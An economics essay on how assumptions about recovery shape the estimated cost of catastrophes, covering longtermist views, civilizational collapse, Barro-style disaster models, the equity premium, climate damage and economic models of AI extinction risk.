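Under logarithmic utility, as the discount rate falls towards zero, the cost of a repaired loss also falls towards zero, the cost of a permanent level loss stays the same, and the cost of a growth scar approaches that of losing everything. The absolute damage from the repaired loss does not shrink, but it is finite and is weighed against an ever longer future. Longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should carry great moral weight, builds on similar reasoning, though its conclusion needs several premises.

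One assumption is that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, calls this the consensus of moral philosophers and cites the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod in support. He also cites experiments by Frederick in which people were roughly indifferent to when other people received benefits. The chance that humanity will die out is a good reason to give distant years less weight, but Ord treats it separately, as uncertainty about how long the future lasts. He attributes to Koopmans the worry that undiscounted welfare adds up to infinity, and avoids this problem by considering only futures of finite length and asking what happens as they get longer.

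The argument also depends on the future being long and valuable. Ord notes that a typical species lasts roughly a million years and that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion more. He plots the value of humanity's condition at each moment, v(t), and takes the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. How to count a larger population is open to dispute, so the height of the curve depends on ethical views as well as forecasts.

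Longtermists then claim that if humanity recovers from a setback, the setback does little more than delay this curve. A delay of d years costs approximately

(v_end − v_now) · d

because humanity spends d more years at its present level and d fewer at its final one. The length of the future does not appear in the formula. A delay of 18 years costs at most 18 years at the final level, whether humanity survives for a thousand centuries or a million.

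If humanity never recovers from a loss, v is lower in every later year, so the total harm grows in proportion to the length of the future. Keeping v just 1 percent below its potential for a million years would be as bad as losing 10,000 years. A 1 in 500 chance of such a loss would be equivalent in expectation to losing 20 years, which is worse than a certain 18-year delay.

This is why longtermists concentrate on losses that cannot be undone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that work on catastrophic risk should aim to protect humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes alongside extinction. William MacAskill adds that the values a society holds at a critical moment might persist for millions of years.

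Economists and longtermists use "permanent" differently. In the AK model, destroying 30 percent of capital causes a permanent level loss, which in an economy growing at 2 percent is also an 18-year delay. The loss is equivalent to 30 percent of consumption at any discount rate, because consumption grows forever and the damaged economy always stays 30 percent behind. If consumption instead grows at 2 percent for 500 years, reaches a ceiling 22,000 times today's level, and stays there for the rest of a million years, the damaged economy reaches the same ceiling 18 years late. Without discounting, and with logarithmic utility, its loss is equivalent to about 0.02 percent of consumption. Even the half-point growth scar is equivalent to a loss of only about 0.08 percent, because the economy still reaches the ceiling, 167 years late.

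If welfare has a ceiling, the loss is also small relative to a long future, even though it is still equivalent to losing 30 percent of consumption. If γ is 2, the value of life is the one Jones uses, population is constant and consumption grows by 2 percent a year forever, a permanent 30 percent loss of consumption does as much total damage as losing between three and four years of human existence at today's level of welfare. The total damage is finite even without discounting, because people eventually become so rich that losing 30 percent of their consumption hardly affects their welfare.

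A longtermist judges a setback by whether it lowers the final level of welfare or brings the end of humanity closer, so a capital loss or scar that would be enormous in a growth model may not be important on that view.

A setback can be a loss or a gain, depending on what determines humanity's end date. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the date, a delay is a loss whenever the future would be better than the present. If humanity ends itself with some later technology, a delay of d years also postpones the end, adding d years at roughly today's level. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, concludes that too little is known about how progress affects the end date to say whether faster progress is good overall. The same uncertainty applies to setbacks that slow progress.

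Ord acknowledges that low discounting makes comparisons depend mainly on assumptions about the very long run, which are often the least reliable part of an economic analysis. He proposes studying long-run effects directly, because heavy discounting avoids the difficulty only by making them too small to matter.

### Would civilization recover from a collapse?

The longtermist ranking depends heavily on how likely humanity is to recover from something much worse than a world war. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, thinks recovery from a catastrophe with hundreds of millions of deaths is significantly more likely than not. He argues that such catastrophes still deserve about as much attention as direct extinction because they are far more probable. For example, if they were twenty times as likely as extinction and humanity failed to recover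 from one in twenty, they would destroy humanity's future as often as extinction would. He thinks AI may be an exception because extinction from AI may be about as likely as a lesser AI catastrophe.

There is some evidence that societies can recover from large setbacks. According to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's 2022 book What We Owe The Future, one World Bank series shows world GDP falling six times since 1960 and passing its old peak within two years each time. Beckstead cites estimates that the Black Death killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's population, yet European civilization continued. Some economic historians argue that the plague sped up later growth because land per person rose, wages more than doubled over the following century, and expensive labour gave people more reason to invest and innovate. Hiroshima had 357,000 inhabitants by 1955, more than most estimates of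 its population before the bomb. MacAskill warns that he chose striking cases of resilience, and that large parts of Hiroshima lay in ruins for years.

None of these cases is comparable to a worldwide industrial collapse. A fall in world GDP during a recession is weak evidence about the effects of an event that kills a third of humanity. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan to recover. The Black Death struck before modern growth began, so there was no scientific and industrial system for it to break. Beckstead notes that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza each seem to have killed less than 5 percent of the world's population. He compares humanity to someone who is tending a sapling and has almost no experience of saplings. If the sapling loses 40 percent of its branches, that person cannot be confident that it will still become a great tree.

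Historians also disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened, which makes it hard to judge whether it would happen again. The historian David Christian argued in an interview with Beckstead that some form of industrialization was close to inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. He pointed to four regions that had little contact with each other but developed along similar lines at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told Beckstead that industrialization required an unusual scientific culture, which arose in Europe and might never have arisen elsewhere. If Mokyr is right, survivors could have food, peace and plenty of people and still not return to modern growth.

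Survivors would already know that industry is possible. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries that have no defence pact with a nuclear power, so much technical knowledge would probably survive a nuclear war. He considers this a reason to expect fewer obstacles to rebuilding industry than to building it the first time, though he concedes that nobody knows how long isolated societies would have taken to industrialize, or whether they all would have.

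Knowledge can survive in libraries without people who can use it. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its small population gradually lost complex tools, and bone tools disappeared entirely about 3,500 years ago. A population of 80 million, about a hundredth of today's, was enough for civilization around 2500 BC, but Matthew van der Merwe objected to MacAskill that growing to a given size is different from shrinking to it. MacAskill illustrates the objection with his own weight, since he was healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six but would die at that weight now.

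Depleting natural resources may make a second attempt harder. Beckstead worries that during a long stall, people could use up nearly all available fossil fuels before finding replacements. The online essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* makes the more general argument that each attempt consumes resources the next one will need.

Research on survival covers only part of the loss from a setback, because a surviving population could remain poor for as long as it lasts. Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, and her view on survival is in the title of 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. She examined technological stagnation in a separate piece, which gives rough probabilities that survivors would recover industry.

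*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an AI disaster would cause irreversible collapse. They have to explain why adaptation and rebuilding would fail, as well as why the disaster would happen. The paper also sets a modest standard for recovery, under which people need not recreate today's institutions or technologies. A civilization whose output stayed on a lower path forever could still count as recovered, although an economist would record a permanent level loss.

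### Setbacks that change what comes afterwards

Output can recover even if values and institutions do not. Beckstead argues that democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and equality for women date mostly from the last few centuries, and that nobody fully understands what sustains them. If a catastrophe struck the most open societies hardest, authoritarian states could gain power over the rest. Consumption might then return to its old path under a government that most people would have rejected, and this would count as a full recovery in the formulas above.

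A damaged political order might last much longer than damaged machines. MacAskill suggests that AI could help whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely, partly because AI systems need not die. A temporary economic setback would then become a permanent loss of the kind longtermists fear most, even if productivity fully recovered.

A setback could also expose people to further disasters. Beckstead points out that existing weapons could continue to spread during a long halt in scientific progress, because spreading them doesn't require inventing new ones. The people who later make decisions about dangerous technology, including AI, might be less careful and live in a more violent world.

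The size of this effect depends on what causes the danger. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. If that risk were spread evenly over the century and an 18-year delay added 18 years of exposure at the same rate, the delay would add a risk of about 3 percent. For a longtermist, that added risk would be far worse than the delay itself. But if the danger comes with particular inventions, people face it whenever they develop those inventions, and a delay adds little risk.

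Beckstead doubts two arguments that a setback would make the future safer: that a catastrophe might serve as a warning, and that it might slow technology more than it slowed social progress and so give people time to prepare. He observes that the 1918 influenza helped the case for preventing pandemics but did much less to make people prepare for nuclear war. He also expects preparing for a technology to become easier as it gets closer, which limits the value of extra decades. He admits that he has not fully justified his conclusion that the harms outweigh these benefits.

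### The people who live through it

People alive during a setback have much more to lose from it than the zero-discount figures suggest. For someone who has forty years left and weights each year equally, losing 30 percent of capital costs about 5 percent of consumption with a capital share of one third, 14 percent with a share of two thirds, and 30 percent in the AK model. The half-point growth scar costs 10 percent. For this person, a slow recovery is worse than a growth scar, the opposite of the longtermist ranking. These figures don't count the people the disaster kills.

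Whether to adopt that point of view depends partly on population ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the loss of all future generations would make extinction far worse than the deaths of 99 percent of humanity. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction harms those who die but not people who never come to exist. Leigh, in the Australian Treasury lecture, finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no value. Someone who rejects his view can still care about future people, because many of them will exist and live with the setback's lasting effects.

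Ord suggests that even people who see no intrinsic value in future people existing would want to prevent a collapse. Aird (2021) replies in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* that this overstates how much people would agree. Some people hold that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. If they think life in a collapsed civilization would still be worth living, they may see little reason to prevent the collapse for the sake of later generations.

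A review of *The Precipice* in the Australian Book Review makes the more practical objection that focusing on existential risk distracts people from disasters short of extinction, which are arguably more pressing. For example, Ord considers even 20°C of warming unlikely to cause extinction, but the reviewer finds little comfort in this given the disasters that 1°C has already brought.

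## What it is worth to remove the risk of disaster

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has to estimate the value of avoiding a setback that may never happen. That value depends heavily on how long the damage would last.

Lucas's estimate that ordinary fluctuations cost Americans about 0.05 percent of consumption rests on the assumption that consumption returns to trend after every shock. If shocks are temporary and γ, risk aversion, also sets the intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES), the cost is roughly

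½ · γ · σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. With γ at 4 and σ at 2 percent, this is 0.08 percent. If each year's shock is permanent, it shifts consumption in every later year too, and the cost becomes roughly

½ · γ · σ² · V

where V is the price of a claim to all future consumption, divided by this year's consumption. In his first calculation of this kind, Barro (2006), in *On the Welfare Costs of Consumption Uncertainty*, put V at 19.7. The cost of the same 2 percent fluctuations is then about 1.5 percent of output, nearly twenty times as much. Barro credits Maurice Obstfeld with the observation that Lucas's figure is so small because his shocks are temporary.

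*Evaluating Risky Consumption Paths* (Obstfeld, 1994) also showed why the IES must be separated from risk aversion when shocks last. Risk aversion determines the welfare loss from a risk in any one year, but the weights used to add up those yearly losses depend on both risk aversion and the IES. If one parameter sets both, raising it changes the result partly for reasons unrelated to risk. Dolmas found that the welfare loss from fluctuations varies greatly with the assumed path of consumption, and that the persistence of shocks determines which preference matters most.

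### Barro's disaster model

In the simplest version of Barro's 2007 model, output follows

log Y(t+1) = log Y(t) + g + u + v

Here g is normal growth of 2.5 percent a year and u is an ordinary shock with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The last term, v, is zero in most years. With probability p a disaster strikes, v equals log(1 − b), and output falls by the fraction b. The equation has no term that returns output to its earlier path, so every disaster permanently lowers the level of output.

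Barro counted 60 large falls in GDP per person in 35 countries over a century, which gives each country a 1.7 percent chance of disaster a year. He also took the sizes of disasters from these falls, which ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent.

The share of output that people would give up every year to be rid of disasters is

1 − [1 − p · V · D · (1−θ)/(γ−1)]^(1/(1−θ))

with

D = E[(1−b)^(1−γ)] − 1 − (γ−1) · E[b]

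where E stands for the average over all disaster sizes and 1/θ is the IES. The first part of D measures how badly disasters hurt people who dislike large losses. The last part subtracts the average loss of output, so that D captures only the cost of the uncertainty.

With γ at 4, the average of (1−b)^(−3) over the historical disasters is 4.05, and D is 4.05 − 1 − 0.87, or 2.18. With θ at 0.5, the factor (1−θ)/(γ−1) is one sixth. V is 20.7 in this calibration, so the term inside the square brackets is

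1 − 0.017 · 20.7 · 2.18 / 6 = 0.872

Its square is 0.76. People would therefore give up 24.0 percent of output each year to remove the risk.

This calculation holds expected growth at 2 percent, so an economy without disasters produces no more on average than one with them, and the result measures only the value people place on certainty. In reality, removing disasters would also remove the losses they cause, which lower average growth by 0.017 × 0.29, or about half a percentage point, each year. Including this gain means dropping the last part of D, which raises D to 3.05 and the value of removing disasters to 32.5 percent of output.

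Barro's third figure, 35.7 percent, comes from the AK version of the model, in which people can also change how much they save once the threat is gone.

The abstract gives a lower number than any of these, "as much as 20%". That figure may be left over from the 2006 paper, where γ also set the IES. With that paper's parameters, the value is about 17 percent if expected growth is fixed and 21 percent if it can rise.

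### The price of growth

None of the three results includes a growth scar. In the first two, growth returns to 2.5 percent as soon as a disaster ends. The half point of extra growth behind the 32.5 percent figure is the disaster losses averaged over all years.

The AK version is easier to misread because removing the risk raises trend growth there, even though a disaster in the model does not lower the growth rate that follows it. People invest more once the threat has gone, and expected growth rises from 2.0 to 4.2 percent a year. The faster growth adds only about three percentage points to the value of removing the risk, because people consume less in order to invest more.

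Another reason not to rely on the 35.7 percent figure is that Pindyck and Wang reconstructed this economy and found that consumption was only 0.38 times investment, whereas the actual ratio is about 3.

In Barro's model, people would give up 2.1 percent of output for an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, which is V multiplied by 0.1. They would give up 1.6 percent to remove all ordinary fluctuations. A scar that lowered growth by half a percentage point a year would cost 9.6 percent of output once it had happened, about a third as much as the average disaster. If every disaster in the model also left such a scar, removing all disasters would be worth about 41 percent of output, up from 32.5 percent.

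The cost of the growth scar looks fairly low because Barro discounts the future at 5.2 percent. At 4 percent, V would be about 27, and a tenth of a point of growth would be worth 2.7 percent of output. The value of removing disasters, with expected growth fixed, would rise from 24 to 31 percent. The discount rate affects this value because most of the disasters that people would pay to avoid lie far in the future, but it doesn't change the percentage cost of a permanent level loss that has already happened.

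### Risk aversion and the stock market

The results are much more sensitive to risk aversion (γ) than to the IES. With γ at 4, reducing the IES from 4 to 0.25 lowers the value of removing disasters only from 24.7 to 17.3 percent. The table shows results for different values of γ, with the IES held at 2. The last column gives the model's predicted equity premium, which is the extra annual return on shares over safe bonds.

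| Risk aversion (γ) | Value of removing disasters, percent of output | Predicted equity premium, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.0 | 5.9 |
| 3.5 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.3 |

Barro argues that only the first two rows deserve attention, because the observed premium is between 4 and 6 points. If people were less afraid of large losses, they would not have demanded such high returns for holding shares. One could keep γ at 3 and still match the premium by assuming that disasters occur in 4.1 percent of years, but removing the risk of disaster would then be worth 60 percent of output.

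The argument works only if fear of disasters explains the premium. Nakamura and colleagues list three other explanations that economists have proposed: people may grow used to a standard of living and resist any fall below it, they may face personal risks that they cannot insure, or they may worry about slow changes in long-run growth. If one of these accounts for most of the premium, stock returns are weak evidence of how much people fear disasters. Values of γ from 1 to 3 then become plausible again, and they imply that removing the risk is worth 5 to 12 percent.

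### If half of the loss comes back

On average, only about half of the loss in the historical disasters was permanent. The effect of this is easier to see if a single disaster size replaces the historical mix. Barro reports that a constant loss of about 40 percent gives roughly the same results as the mix when γ is 4. This is well above the average loss of 29 percent because the worst disasters affect the results most.

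Suppose that every disaster lowers output by 40 percent. The permanent loss, b, is 0.40 if none of that is recovered and 0.20 if half of it is soon recovered. The other parameters stay the same, but V has to be recalculated for each case.

| Step | No recovery (b = 0.40) | Half recovered (b = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| (1−b)^(−3) | 4.63 | 1.95 |
| D, after subtracting 1 and 3b | 2.43 | 0.35 |
| V | 20.3 | 23.0 |
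| 0.017 · V · D / 6 | 0.140 | 0.023 |
| Value of removing disasters | 26 percent | 5 percent |

Halving the permanent loss cuts the value of removing the risk by more than four fifths, because each further loss falls on people who are already poorer. With γ at 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth 2.4 times as much to somebody who has lost 20 percent as to somebody who has lost nothing, and 7.7 times as much to somebody who has lost 40 percent, so the second 20 points of a 40 percent loss do far more harm than the first.

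The contrast is less extreme if removing disasters also restores the output they destroy on average. The two values are then about 37 and 12 percent. Average losses fall in proportion to b, and only the cost of uncertainty falls faster.

Gourio found that stock returns also depend heavily on the largest disasters. His version of the model predicts an equity premium of 3.5 percent when governments sometimes default on their bonds during disasters. Leaving out the ten falls of more than 40 percent reduces the premium to 0.8 percent.

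The 5 percent figure is too low, however, because it ignores the temporary part of the loss. People would still spend some years with up to 40 percent less output, and they would pay something to avoid that. The amount depends on how long the recovery takes, which Barro's formula cannot represent.

### What recoveries do to the equity premium

Gourio added recoveries to the model. In the year after a disaster, consumption returns to its old path with some probability, and otherwise the loss is permanent. He kept γ at 4 and calculated the equity premium for several values of the IES.

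| IES | No recovery | 30 percent chance | 60 percent chance | 90 percent chance | Certain recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.31 | 4.62 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 7.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.03 | 2.26 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 2.69 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.31 | 2.42 | 1.52 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

With an IES of 2, a guaranteed recovery nearly eliminates the premium. Dividends fall only briefly, so share prices fall much less than dividends do, and shares are not very risky. With an IES of 0.25, a guaranteed recovery more than doubles the premium. People who are poor this year and expect to be much richer next year want to borrow, which drives up interest rates. High rates make future dividends worth less today. If the IES is low, this effect outweighs the better outlook for dividends, and share prices fall further than they would have if no recovery were expected.

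People are better off with a chance of recovery, whatever their IES, because it raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none. Removing disasters is therefore worth less when recovery is possible. The reversal in the first row concerns the price of shares in a bad year, and shows that the equity premium can move in the opposite direction from the welfare cost of disasters.

Gourio doubts the low value of the IES because it implies enormous interest rates after a disaster, which nobody has observed, though he allows that people may not have expected the recoveries. The high value also has a weakness, because it implies that share prices rise slightly relative to dividends after a disaster. The American evidence on this is less clear than one might expect, since the ratio of share prices to earnings fell only from 20.2 just before the crash of 1929 to 17.8 at the bottom in September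 1932.

Nakamura and colleagues have a different argument for a high IES. In their model, disasters unfold over about six years, so when one begins, people expect worse to come and want to save. With a low IES, they want to save so much that share prices in the model surge at the start of a disaster, whereas real share prices usually crash.

They then compared their estimated disasters, which are partly reversed, with two harsher versions. All three use an IES of 2, and the target is a premium of 4.8 percent, the historical premium adjusted for company debt.

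| Disasters | Premium with γ at 6.4 | γ needed to match the data |
|---|---|---|
| Over several years, partly reversed | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Over several years, permanent | 10 | 4.4 |
| In a single year, permanent | 47 | 3.0 |

Removing the recovery doubles the premium. Compressing the whole loss into one year then multiplies the premium by almost five, because share prices collapse when consumption is lowest. When the loss is spread over several years, share prices crash at the start, years before consumption reaches its lowest point.

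Nakamura and colleagues infer that the welfare cost of fluctuations is much larger than in a model without disasters, and much smaller than in one with sudden and permanent disasters. They are surely right about the direction, but the tenfold difference between the first and last rows probably exaggerates the difference in welfare. A permanent loss that takes six years to arrive is only a little less bad than an immediate one, though it has a very different effect on share prices.

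They also ran a version without the temporary part of the loss, in which consumption falls gradually to its lower path without a later recovery. This reduced the premium from 4.8 percent to 3.0 percent, so the temporary part accounts for roughly 40 percent of the original premium. The 5 percent in the earlier calculation may therefore leave out a good deal.

How much recoveries lower the estimated value of prevention also depends on whether the modeller changes γ. If γ stays at 4, reducing the permanent loss from 40 percent to 20 percent lowers the value greatly, as shown above. But a modeller who wants to match the observed equity premium has to raise γ when losses are smaller. In the single-size version of Barro's model, γ would have to be nearly 12 for disasters with b at 0.20 to produce the same premium as disasters with b at 0.40. With V held at 20.7, removing the smaller disasters would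 then be worth about 24 percent of output, and almost the whole effect of the recovery would disappear.

A γ of 12 is hard to believe, because it means that a person offered an even chance of consuming 100 or 50 would accept about 53 for certain instead. Barro himself objects to a rival theory because it needs a γ of around 10. It seems more reasonable to keep γ within the usual range and conclude that partly reversed disasters explain only some of the premium. The value of removing these disasters is then well below 24 percent.

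### Ordinary recessions

Jordà and colleagues apply the same reasoning to smaller and more frequent losses. They estimate that a person who lives 80 years can expect one or two rare disasters and about 12 other recessions, three of them with a financial crisis. In their 2022 estimates, an ordinary recession lowers consumption by 3.8 percent after ten years, and one with a financial crisis lowers it by 8.1 percent.

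To value these losses, they compared 10,000 years of simulated consumption with a smooth path. They used a γ of 4, which also sets the IES. The smooth path has no recession losses, so it grows faster on average, as in Barro's 32.5 percent calculation.

The share of consumption people would give up to avoid economic fluctuations depends on how many recessions involve a financial crisis. If a quarter do, as in the peacetime data since 1870, the share is 12 percent. If about half do, as in the data since 1985, it is 15 percent. With no financial crises, as in the 1950s and 1960s, it is still 9 percent. For random fluctuations with no special losses after recessions, it is only about 1 percent.

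Much of this value depends on whether ordinary recessions do permanent damage. When Jordà and colleagues assumed that only financial crises do, the 12 percent fell to 5 and the 15 percent to 9. They say their data clearly reject this assumption, but they include the calculation for readers who are convinced it is true.

In their 2020 version, Jordà and colleagues had themselves assumed full recovery within ten years after normal recessions, calling this conservative, and estimated a lasting loss only for financial crises. With the mix of recessions since 1985, the cost was still 15 percent because they estimated heavier losses from financial crises. The two versions give the same total but differ on which recessions do the lasting damage, and a government would need to know that before choosing between stabilizing the economy in general and regulating banks.

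### A tax to limit catastrophes

Historical records may be a poor guide to disasters that have never happened. Pindyck and Wang therefore inferred the risk from American share returns between 1947 and 2008, assuming that investors price in dangers that have not yet occurred. In their AK model, shocks destroy random fractions of the capital stock. They estimated the frequency and size of these shocks from the variance and skewness of returns and how often extreme returns occurred. Their estimates are a shock about every 1.4 years with an average loss of 4 percent, and a 1.7 percent chance each year of losing at least 15 percent.

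In the model, the value of prevention is the highest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept for it. People would pay about 52 percent to remove all shocks to capital. They would pay 16 percent to limit the loss from any shock to 10 percent of the capital stock, 7 percent for a limit of 15 percent, and under 1 percent for a limit of 25 percent.

Most of the 52 percent comes from shocks that nobody would call a disaster, so it is not comparable with Barro's results. The 7 percent is more comparable, and it is much lower than Barro's 24 to 36 percent even though large shocks are about as frequent. It is lower because the worst losses are rarer in Pindyck and Wang's model. A loss of 25 percent or more happens about once in 1,100 years in their model, compared with about once in 130 years per country in Barro's record.

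Pindyck and Wang's figures for smaller shocks are probably too high. In their model, removing ordinary fluctuations, as distinct from sudden shocks, would be worth 44 percent of consumption, compared with Barro's 1.6 percent of output. They set the size of these fluctuations at 13.5 percent a year to match share prices, whereas consumption in rich countries varies by about 2 percent. They argue that share prices contain more information about risk. But the welfare formula is based on consumption, which does not fluctuate nearly as much as share prices.

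All these losses are permanent. Pindyck and Wang acknowledge that recoveries would reduce the tax rates, but they don't say by how much. Barro's formula suggests that the effect would be greatest for the largest shocks, where the dislike of risk matters most. Pindyck and Wang's insurance calculations are consistent with this. Insurance against shocks of any size would cost 1.3 times the expected loss, but insurance that covered only losses of 40 percent or more would cost 5.6 times.

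### The same dispute in climate economics

Climate economists also have to decide whether damage lowers output or its growth. In many models, a given amount of warming reduces each year's output by a given percentage. In others, it lowers the growth rate for as long as the warming lasts.

Suppose one degree of warming lowers output by 1 percent in the first year and the temperature then stays constant. Two models fit that year's data equally well. In one, the warming lowers the level of output, and the economy is still 1 percent below its old path after fifty years. In the other, it lowers growth by one percentage point every year, and the gap after fifty years is 39 percent.

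A hot year followed by a normal one would be more informative. If heat lowers only the level of output, the economy should rebound with a year of above-trend growth when the temperature falls. If heat lowers growth, the loss should remain. The effects can also build up slowly and then stop, as with the cyclones Hsiang and Jina studied, which slowed growth for about fifteen years. Someone who looked only at the first decade might have projected a century of slower growth.

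Pindyck and Wang cite estimates that catastrophic warming would reduce world GDP by 10 to 30 percent. In Barro's calibration, a permanent 20 percent loss in the level of GDP would be as bad as permanently lowering growth by 1.1 percentage points. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1 percent, it would be as bad as lowering growth by 0.22 points. A growth scar that small would be practically impossible to detect in a few decades of data, but adding it to the original loss would double the damage estimate.

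### Several catastrophes at once

The valuations so far treat one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting catastrophes* that this can lead to bad decisions when society faces several dangers, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost, society should not necessarily avert them all.

The version of Barro's formula in which γ also sets the IES can illustrate why. Suppose γ is 4 and there are three unrelated threats, and removing any one of them alone is worth 20 percent of consumption and costs 15 percent.

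| Threats removed | Worth, percent of consumption | Cost, percent of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 15 |
| Two | 30 | 28 |
| Three | 36 | 39 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but removing all three risks would leave people worse off than doing nothing, and the best choice is to remove just one. The benefits grow more slowly than the costs for two reasons. People who have already given up part of their consumption value the rest more highly, and a future with fewer disasters is richer, so the next reduction in risk adds less to welfare.

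Pindyck and Wang's results have the same property. People would pay 52 percent to remove sudden shocks and 44 percent to remove ordinary fluctuations, but only 79 percent to remove both.

Assumptions about recovery therefore affect which disasters seem worth preventing, as well as the value of preventing any one of them. If a modeller treats the damage from one threat as permanent and the damage from another as half reversed, the first will look several times as valuable to prevent, and paying to prevent it may leave too little to justify preventing the second. A comparison between threats is fair only if the evidence for permanence is equally good in each case.

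Counting deaths can also change the order. Barro's formula, as he points out, counts only lost consumption, so it assigns almost no value to preventing another pandemic like that of 1918. When Martin and Pindyck included the value of the lives lost, they found that people would give up 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

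## What economic models of AI catastrophe assume about recovery

Barro and the economists who followed him took the size and frequency of disasters from history. AI catastrophes have no such record, so modelers have to assume what people lose and whether they ever get it back. Several economists chose to model extinction, which rules out recovery. In models where people survive, the results depend heavily on how long the losses are assumed to last, and papers often discuss this assumption only briefly.

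### Extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones weighs faster growth against a chance that AI kills everyone. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, society should not start using it. With risk aversion (γ) at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

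In the second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. If it survives, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. With γ at 2, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1 percent, because utility has a ceiling. If AI also halved mortality, the limit would be 29 percent, since the ceiling does not apply to extra years of life.

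Jones does not consider a catastrophe that people survive, but his formula can be used to value one. Suppose that a failed adoption of AI kills nobody, lowers consumption by 30 percent and leaves growth at 2 percent. The acceptable chance of failure rises from 4.9 percent, the figure for extinction, to 61 percent if the loss is permanent and 79 percent if the gap closes by 5.3 percent a year. If the failure causes no immediate loss but permanently lowers growth from 2 to 1.5 percent, the acceptable chance is 82 percent. These three setbacks differ much less from one another than from extinction, which in this calibration is about 30 times as bad as a permanent 30 percent loss.

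In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of existing lives. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

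The same arithmetic gives a much smaller figure for a setback that kills no one. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, a 1 percent chance of permanently losing 30 percent of consumption has an expected cost of $4,800. If the gap closes by 5.3 percent a year, the expected cost falls to about $2,000. These figures leave out discounting and risk aversion, but neither would bring them close to $100,000.

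Growiec and Prettner allow extinction to come long after AI has taken over. They split the probability of doom into four parts: that AI capable of replacing all human labour arrives (p1), that it takes control of the main decisions (p2), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p3), and that initially good goals go wrong later and cannot be corrected (p4). This gives

p(doom) = p1 · p2 · p3 + p1 · p2 · (1 − p3) · p4

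They then ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept. With a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent under AI and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (They write 0.0028 percent in the text, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028.) Under logarithmic utility, the limit is 45 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would accept AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

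The low limit is due in large part to the high value they implicitly place on life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has zero utility. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration, and extinction is about 1,400 times as bad as a permanent 30 percent loss of consumption.

One of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios leaves survivors. The AI that runs the economy stops working, and people have to rebuild capital and recover technology by their own labour, possibly from a primitive state amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner say that whether this threatens humanity's existence depends on conditions at the time.

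Their utility function has a strange implication if everyone survives. Suppose consumption grows by 30 percent a year for fifty years and the AI then fails with certainty. A planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would still choose AI if people kept at least 8 percent of today's consumption and growth resumed at 1.75 percent a year. If growth never resumed, they would have to keep at least 13 percent. The planner would reject the same fifty years if they ended in extinction. The planner accepts such a deep collapse largely because, with discounting at 3 percent a year, welfare after it counts for less than a quarter as much as welfare today. The calculation also ignores deaths, which a collapse of that depth would surely cause.

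### Sectors that cannot switch back

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a disaster as the discovery that a new technology has harmful uses. Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year and a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. From then on, every sector still using the new technology suffers yearly damage worth one to five times its output. Half of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back to the old one.

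The disaster destroys no capital. In the sectors that cannot switch back, the damage continues forever and grows as the technology improves. The other sectors avoid the damage by returning to the old technology at once, but they lose the extra output and the faster growth. If the disaster comes after 40 years in which the new technology has improved by 3.8 percent a year, their output falls by 51 percent when they switch. This is a large drop in the level of output, with a growth scar as well, compared with a future in which AI keeps working, but it leaves these sectors no worse off than in an economy that never adopted AI.

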